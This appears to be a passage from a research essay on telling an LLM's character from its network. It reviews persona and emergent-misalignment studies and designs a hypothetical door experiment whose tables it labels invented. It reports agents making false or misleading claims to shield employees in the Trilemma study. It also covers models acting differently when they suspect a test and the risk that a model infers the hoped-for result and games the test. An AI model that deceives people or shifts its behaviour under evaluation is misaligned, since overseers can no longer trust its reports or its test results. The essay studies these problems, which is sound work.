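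They mainly used a truth probe, trained on 800 true and 800 false statements and scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also challenged the model after it made a false claim, telling it that many experts disagree, and checked whether it stood by the claim. In a further test, they asked questions whose answers depend on the claim.

Llama 3.3 70B answered in character in every test of identity when given only a prompt, but its internal representation of truth hardly changed. The researchers then changed the weights in three ways. They trained the model on 300 in-character answers. They also used Open Character Training, a longer procedure that starts from a written description of the character's voice and worldview. For comparison, they produced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, makes a model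 behave badly on unrelated topics. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the bottom row, which concerns other claims, the shift is for falsehoods about historical atrocities, and the percentages cover a wider range of false statements. The shifts in the smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, were in the same order but lower.

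Models with the lightest training often backed down without leaving the role. A model playing Darwin, for example, would give up the aether but keep talking as Darwin. These models defended claims that were both true and accepted at the time much more often, in 65 per cent of cases. They almost never defended false claims that the character would have rejected. The probe's score for a claim also partly predicted whether the model would defend it. As the score rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, the rate of defence rose from about 7 to 27 per cent.

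The prompted Darwin could be a character who believes in the aether, played by a network that doesn't, in which case the network would have beliefs of its own. Alternatively, the contrast could be between two characters, because the developers trained both models to answer as modern assistants and the probe may be detecting what the Assistant would say. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe might also respond to how plausible a statement sounds, and they use "belief" only as shorthand for what the probe and the challenges show.

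They did find that the network contains information about the character's opinions. A separate probe could distinguish claims the character would accept from those he would reject, and its direction in the activations was almost at right angles to the direction for truth. So the network seems to represent what is true separately from what Darwin would say. By analogy, it could represent that the gold is harmless while it writes Otto as afraid of the curse.

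Deeper training makes it harder to distinguish the character from the network. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so any new belief belongs to the character policy. Open Character Training does change them, and afterwards Llama was also 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern facts that people in the character's era would have rejected. The character's worldview had begun to affect the network. However, these experiments tested beliefs, and none of the characters had goals.

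### What does the model add to a role?

Zhang and colleagues gave their characters goals. They stopped 40 stories 50 to 70 per cent of the way through and turned 118 characters into personas. Six models from different companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then played the characters from that point on. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the consequences of the characters' actions, so the model that wrote a choice didn't also write its result.

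When the experimenters removed a persona for comparison, they kept only the character's name, location and factual memories. A judge model labeled the actions taken with and without the persona as yield, hold, press, oppose or cross, according to how hard the character pushed. "Cross" means crossing a line by force, threat, theft or deception. The judge also read the persona without seeing the character's actions and chose which labels would fit it.

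Zhang and colleagues describe a choice as the product of two influences:

π(a | c, h) ∝ q_c(a | h) · w(a | h)

Here a is the action, h is the story so far, q_c measures how strongly persona c favours the action, and w measures how readily the model produces it in any role. Suppose the gold is behind a dangerous-looking door that the model would open only 30 per cent of the time without a persona. If Greta's persona favours opening the door by nine to one, her odds of opening it are 9 × 30/70, or about 3.9 to 1, which is a probability of 79 per cent. If Otto's persona disfavours it by nine to one, he opens it less than 5 per cent of the time. The model's low baseline rate makes both characters less likely to open the door, although they still want opposite things.

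The equation alone doesn't show that any such caution exists, because one can always choose q_c to make the product match what a character does. The equation becomes a real claim about the network if a single w fits many characters.

The main results cover 2,824 decisions by characters who could still answer questions about their persona correctly. Between 80 and 86 per cent of the actions fitted the persona, depending on the model. But only 7 to 18 per cent both fitted the persona and had a different label from the model's default action, because the default usually fitted the persona anyway. When the default didn't fit, the character followed the persona in 54 to 68 per cent of cases with five of the models and in 36 per cent with Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the persona called for crossing a line, the character did something milder a fifth of the time.

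A character could also describe its values perfectly but fail to act on them. One called Isolde put her own supremacy above every moral restraint and said so in every interview. Yet when her persona called for force, she chose a more cautious course, as the model did without the persona. Across all the characters, the interview scores for personality were almost useless for predicting how often the persona changed a choice.

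Some of the differences between a character and the default may be due to chance. If a policy picks one label 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, two draws from it will differ 18 per cent of the time, which is how often the persona changed the label under the most responsive model. But chance wouldn't explain why the changes lean in one direction. Under five of the six models, the persona clearly made characters push harder on average.

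The stories drifted towards less tension and fewer resolutions under all six actor models. Only seven of 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the 40 original stories had resolved their central conflict. The drift can't be a peculiarity of one actor model, but it might partly come from GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the story world in every replay.

Of these studies, the one by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to comparing the character with the network, because it changed both. But if the default is the Assistant's, w measures only how the Assistant limits the other characters.

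### What the studies varied

The adaptation test also depends on changing what actions do, and in these studies that rarely happened.

| Study | Character | Effects of actions | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* | One role, with encouragement or discouragement in one experiment | Same rules, with random slips in some tasks | Eight models |
| *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* | One role | Same rules, with and without a door for the key | One model |
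| Xu and Rivera | None assigned | No actions beyond text | One model with different training |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | 15 historical personas | No actions beyond text | Two main models, with and without further training |
| Zhang and colleagues | 118 characters, with and without their personas | Different stories, but no deliberate changes to the rules | Six models |

None of the five studies varied the character, the effects of actions and the network together, so it is hard to explain the caution in the story experiments. If a model steers all its characters away from force because force tends to end badly, it should stop in a world where the forceful choice is the safe one. If it still steers them away from force there, under every persona, the caution is more like a fixed rule about how to write characters.

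## How would one test a character and the network separately?

An experiment can separate the character from the network by varying the character and the effects of actions independently, then checking whether the choices follow the character or the effects. The setup with Greta's two doors is enough to do this. The design below comes from the definitions, and all its results are invented.

### Setting up the doors

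The investigator first names the candidates for agency, which are the policies of particular characters and the network with its weights fixed. Three characters are enough, such as Greta, who wants gold, Otto, who believes gold is cursed, and Nora, a visitor whose opening text gives her name and situation but no goal. The rest of the text is identical for all three, so any difference in their choices comes from the sentences about them.

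The decision is which door the character opens, and the outcome is whether the character gets the gold. The program that runs the game should also record answers that name neither door. Otto might stay outside to avoid the gold, and discarding those runs would make him look less averse to it.

The game needs one more variable, the room that the character reaches. The gold is in either the room on the marked side or the other room. When the doors work, each leads to the room behind it. When the investigator disconnects them, a revolving floor carries the character to one of the two rooms at random, whichever door the character opened. The gold still has a definite place, so the investigator can move it and see whether the choices respond, even though the choice of door no longer helps anyone reach it. This is the structural mechanism intervention of Kenton and colleagues, and it works like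 ice that carries the mouse to a random side.

Combining three characters, two places for the gold, and doors that do or don't work gives 12 conditions. In each, the program puts the mark on the left or right at random, so that a habit of going left can't be mistaken for an interest in the mark. The program also places the gold and reports the result, because a network that wrote the result could make any choice succeed.

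The characters must be able to learn which condition they are in. The opening text can state where the gold is and whether the doors work, or a character can play repeated rounds and find out from the program's reports. Kenton and colleagues measure a policy only after learning has settled, so only the last round of each run would count. If the doors are disconnected, the character still reaches the room it chose half the time, so the doors will appear to work for all ten rounds in about one run in 1,000. Twenty rounds would leave time to adjust but take twenty times the compute. A network may also treat its own earlier choices as evidence about the gold, so a failure only in the repeated-round version would be hard to interpret. It makes sense to start by announcing the conditions, then repeat the most informative ones with trial rounds.

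### How many runs?

Suppose that Greta opens the marked door 80 per cent of the time and the investigator wants to estimate this to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The standard formula gives

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

runs per condition, or about 2,950 for all 12.

That is enough to detect large effects, but the verdict depends on differences between conditions, which are estimated less precisely. With 246 runs per condition, the margin of error is 7 points for the difference between a rate near 80% and one near 20%, and 9 points for the difference between two rates near 50%. The 9-point margin is a problem because a character passes only if moving the gold makes no difference once the doors are disconnected, and showing that an effect is absent takes more data than showing that a large one is present. If the investigator decides in advance to ignore effects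 below 10 points, a margin of about 5 would be reasonable. Reaching it takes 769 runs in each of the six disconnected conditions, which brings the total to about 6,100.

It is better to write 246 paraphrases of the opening text and use each once per condition than to repeat one text 246 times, which would measure the response to that text very well but show little about Greta in general. Runs that share a wording tend to resemble each other, so repeating a wording adds less information than using a new one. With 41 wordings used six times each, and a correlation of 0.2 between runs of the same wording, 246 runs provide only as much information as 123 independent ones.

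The sampling settings also affect the results. Many programs draw tokens at a "temperature" below 1, which makes probable tokens even more probable. At a temperature of 0.7, a door that the network gives an 80 per cent probability is chosen 88 per cent of the time. To measure the network's own probabilities, the investigator should set the temperature to 1.

### From the results to a verdict

The table gives invented results for 246 runs per condition, as the percentage of runs in which each character opened the marked door.

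| Character | Doors work, gold on marked side | Doors work, gold on unmarked side | Disconnected, gold on marked side | Disconnected, gold on unmarked side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | 81 | 19 | 52 | 49 |
| Otto | 22 | 79 | 48 | 51 |
| Nora | 54 | 47 | 51 | 50 |

When the doors work, moving the gold changes Greta's rate by 62 points. When the doors are disconnected, the change is 3 points, so 59 points of her response (±11) depend on her choice having an effect. Otto's response is about as strong but in the opposite direction. Nora's 7 points are within the margin of error.

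The goal changes with the character, and the choices track the gold only while the doors work, so Greta and Otto pass the adaptation test if one treats the announcement as news of a changed mechanism rather than as another observation. The pass is provisional because, with this many runs, the true value behind Greta's 3 points could be anywhere from −6 to 12.

The same runs can be used to estimate MEG by replacing the expectation in the formula with an average over recorded behaviour, as MacDermott and colleagues point out. They call this estimate unbiased, which is true for a fixed model policy, but choosing the skill level β to fit the same runs raises the score slightly. For gold, Greta scores 0.21 nats, Otto 0.17 (or −0.17 with a sign) and Nora 0.002. Someone who tossed a coin in all 492 runs with working doors would score 0.001 on average and above 0.004 about one time in twenty, so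 Nora's score is no evidence of a goal. When the doors are disconnected, MEG for gold is always zero, so the investigator has to compare the raw choice rates instead.

The agent-device comparison depends on the runs with disconnected doors. While the doors work, "she wants gold" and "she opens the door on the gold's side" predict Greta's choices equally well if both allow for errors. Once the doors are disconnected, someone who wants gold has no reason to prefer either door, but the rule still predicts that she will choose the gold's side 81 per cent of the time. The goal predicts her choices in those 492 runs better than the rule does, by about 109 nats. A longer rule, "open the door on the gold's side if the doors work", would again predict her choices as well as the goal does, but would take a few extra bits to state.

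### Mixed patterns

Other results would support different verdicts. The middle columns give the percentage of runs in which each character gets the gold while the doors work, averaged over its two places.

| Greta | Otto | Nora | Still tracks the gold when disconnected? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 50 | No | The characters pass |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | No | A shared goal, which points to the network |
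| 89 | 33 | 67 | No | Characters and network both contribute |
| 80 | 20 | 67 | No | The characters pass, and Nora has a lean of her own |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | No | Neither passes for gold |
| 80 | 20 | 50 | Yes | Neither passes, because the choices follow the wording |

The numbers in the third row come from assuming that Greta's persona multiplies the odds of going for gold by four, Otto's divides them by four, and the network doubles them for everyone. Greta's odds are then 8 to 1, Otto's 1 to 2 and Nora's 2 to 1. Without Nora, the investigator couldn't distinguish this from a case in which the network has no lean and Greta's opening text is more forceful than Otto's. In that case, Nora would get the gold half the time.

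In the fourth row, Greta and Otto are exactly balanced, so whatever draws Nora to the gold doesn't affect them. A likely explanation is that a character without a goal of her own behaves like the Assistant.

Even a result of 80 per cent for every character would need a further check. Otto's text says that the gold is cursed. If he seeks it anyway, the network may have a goal that overrides his, or it may just have failed to take that sentence into account. An investigator could ask Otto about the curse. They could also test more characters, since three is a small sample for generalising about a network that can write millions.

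A character can have a strong habit and still score 50 per cent. If every character opens the marked door four times out of five, wherever the gold is, each gets the gold in half the runs, and neither the characters nor the network passes the test. But the test covers only gold, and the characters may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure.

Real results would probably fall between the rows. Greta's response might be 60 points with working doors and 25 with disconnected ones. Under a strict reading of the adaptation test, gold would then not count as her utility, even though more than half of her response depends on the doors working. Reporting both numbers would be more informative than giving a verdict.

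### Testing the training process

Sampling from one network, however often, can't show what its training would have produced in other circumstances. Suppose developers reward a network for finding gold, always put the gold behind the marked door, and end up with a character, Greta, who opens the marked door 99 per cent of the time. Perhaps training would have led her to open the other door if the gold had been there. Or perhaps she already preferred marked doors because of stories in the pretraining data, and the reward made little difference. Both explanations predict the same behaviour from this network, so more runs can't distinguish them.

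The investigator has to train more networks, all from the same pretrained weights. One group trains with the gold on the marked side and another with the gold on the unmarked side. Two more groups do the same with disconnected doors. The training process passes if the trained policies follow the gold only when the doors work. With five networks per group, to allow for chance differences in training, this takes 20 training runs, and the sample size is 20 no matter how many times each network plays.

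### What can go wrong

An opening text can give away the answer. If it says that Greta always opens the door with the gold behind it, the network only has to copy the sentence, and she will probably keep choosing that door when the doors are disconnected. The text should state separately what she wants and where the gold is, so that the network has to combine the two.

The wish can be less explicit. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a simulated office chat in which AI agents divide up tasks for their employees. Two of the employees say in private messages that they refuse to work with a colleague called Bob, but the instructions only ask their agents to handle the staffing. Of 140 such agents, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. In a variation, one employee told her agent outright which task she wanted, and the rates of false and misleading claims barely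 changed. Greta's love of gold could similarly appear in a letter to her sister.

If the model lacks the skill to play the game, all three characters choose doors without regard to where the gold is, so they seem to have no goals. Plain questions outside the story can reveal this lack of skill. If the model can work out which door leads to the gold only 60 per cent of the time, a Greta who succeeds 58 per cent of the time is using most of the model's ability. The investigator should also ask the model whether it matters which door someone opens when the floor revolves. A model that answers wrongly may keep sending Greta towards the gold even though her choice of door makes no difference. She will then seem to be following the wording, but the cause is a misunderstanding of how the building works.

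When the test has repeated rounds, the character, Greta, may drift, which would show up as a success rate that changes with the round number after she has had time to learn. Zhang and colleagues checked for drift by interviewing each character at five points in the story, using separate copies of the text so that the answers never became part of the original. Between 66 and 83 per cent of characters passed, depending on the model. Without the persona in its context, GPT-5.5 first inferred the character from the story, then matched the persona less and less as the text grew. With the persona in the context, the typical character didn't drift, so Greta's opening text should stay in the context throughout.

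The investigator should report the results with and without the runs in which Greta fails her interview. A Greta who has lost interest in gold will tend both to fail the interview and to miss the gold, so discarding those runs raises her score.

The hardest of these problems is separating the default assistant from the network. Giving Nora no stated goal doesn't make her the bare network. If she avoids a door that looks dangerous, she may be doing what the Assistant would do.

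An investigator can compare the network with a version that has had only pretraining, if the developers have released one. A lean that is missing from that version must come from post-training. Checking whether Greta and Otto share the lean then shows whether it belongs to the Assistant alone or to every character. The investigator can also remove the persona just before a single decision, as Zhang and colleagues did. If the investigator deletes the sentence about Greta's love of gold but keeps her record of nineteen rounds in the context, the next choice shows how much of her behaviour now comes from the record.

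### When the model notices the test

A model that remarks that a text adventure with two doors is a game is correct. The problem arises if it also infers what the investigator hopes to find. It could then produce the pattern that counts as a pass by sending Greta to the gold while the doors work and choosing at random when they don't. This would look like Greta's interest in gold even though it came from the model trying to pass the test.

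Taraz and colleagues offer a way to distinguish harmless remarks from worrying ones. They examined the reasoning of 350 agents from seven models and sorted the remarks that stepped outside the story into four kinds:

- *Frame*: the situation is a test or a simulation.
- *Mechanics*: how the simulation runs, such as a clock that advances with each command.
- *Objective*: what the test is for, or what its designers want.
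- *Fictionality*: the people or the company aren't real.

An AI judge collected 3,768 candidate sentences, but a second check found that the agents treated the world as constructed in only 38 per cent of them. Most of the rest were accurate, since these agents were assistants that wake up when a message arrives. Of the 350 agents, 90 (26 per cent) suspected that someone had made up the situation, the people or the data. The rate ranged from 2 per cent for Kimi K3 to 74 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Seventy-three of those 90 agents had speculated about the purpose of the scenario, the kind of remark that matters most for Greta.

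Suspicion made little visible difference to what the agents did. Among the agents of the two employees who were avoiding Bob, 83 per cent of those that suspected a test made false or misleading claims, compared with 74 per cent of those that showed no awareness of one. Most of the suspicious agents came from the two DeepSeek models, which deceived at similar rates whether or not they suspected a test. Taraz and colleagues conclude that the data rule out a large effect but not a modest one, which may slightly overstate what the data show. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −6 to 23 percentage points, even before accounting for some of these agents having played in the same runs, and an effect of 20 points would matter a good deal in the door experiment.

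Other evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews one study in which a model's answers changed little when remarks about being tested were added to its reasoning. In other studies it reviews, such remarks made models refuse more requests or take fewer covert actions. It also describes models that behaved more safely in tests after training on documents about how such tests work, although they never mentioned being tested.

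So reading a model's remarks isn't enough to tell whether it is responding to a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) discusses a model that researchers had trained to add type hints, a kind of optional label, to its Python code during tests but not in ordinary use. The model sometimes added them without having mentioned a test. Greta's doors offer no such sign, and she may be responding to the experiment even if she never mentions it.

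The investigator can instead vary the cues that the model could notice. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) takes tasks from the UK AI Security Institute's everyday use of a coding assistant and runs them through its testing software. This separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment. The investigator could likewise keep the structure of the door experiment but change its setting, for example by asking an assistant to choose which of two warehouses to search for a spare part.

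An easier check is to vary the stated expectation. In half the runs, the text could say that the designers expect treasure hunters to follow the gold, and in the other half that they expect treasure hunters to ignore the gold. If Greta gets the gold 81 per cent of the time with the first sentence and 60 per cent with the second, some of her apparent interest in gold is an interest in meeting expectations.

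### What access does each step need?

Anyone who can send text to a model and read the replies can run all 12 conditions, conduct the interviews and ask the questions about skill. They can also try the other policies that MEG requires, because they write the game themselves.

If the investigator has access to token probabilities, the probabilities of "left" and "right" give the exact choice rate for each wording, and the investigator needs many runs only to cover different wordings. This works less well for models that reason before they answer. The probability of "left" then depends on the preceding reasoning, so the investigator still has to sample many lines of reasoning and average over them.

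An investigator with access to the network's activations can look in them for information about the doors, or steer them towards or away from awareness of being tested and see whether the choices change. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an earlier study in which such steering changed safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied across models. MacDermott and colleagues hope to extend MEG to goals stated in terms of a network's hidden states. They also suggest that understanding the algorithm inside a network might reveal which variables it pursues more reliably than behaviour does when the situation changes.

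To test the training process, an investigator must be able to train the model's weights further. For a commercial model, this usually requires the company's cooperation. An outsider could use an open model, but the result would apply only to that model and training method.

Outsiders face additional problems with closed models. The providers of the two closed models in *Trilemma* returned only summaries of the reasoning, so Taraz and colleagues couldn't check whether those agents recognised their own claims as false. They also note that nobody can repeat the runs exactly if a company changes or withdraws a model.

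An outsider can still test whether Greta adapts. If her choices follow the gold while the doors work and stop following it when the doors don't, across hundreds of wordings, then the character that this service produces passes the adaptation test for gold. The outsider can also show that Greta, Otto and Nora share a lean. But samples alone can't show whether that lean comes from the network's pretraining, from the Assistant that post-training produced, or from hidden instructions that the company adds to the context.
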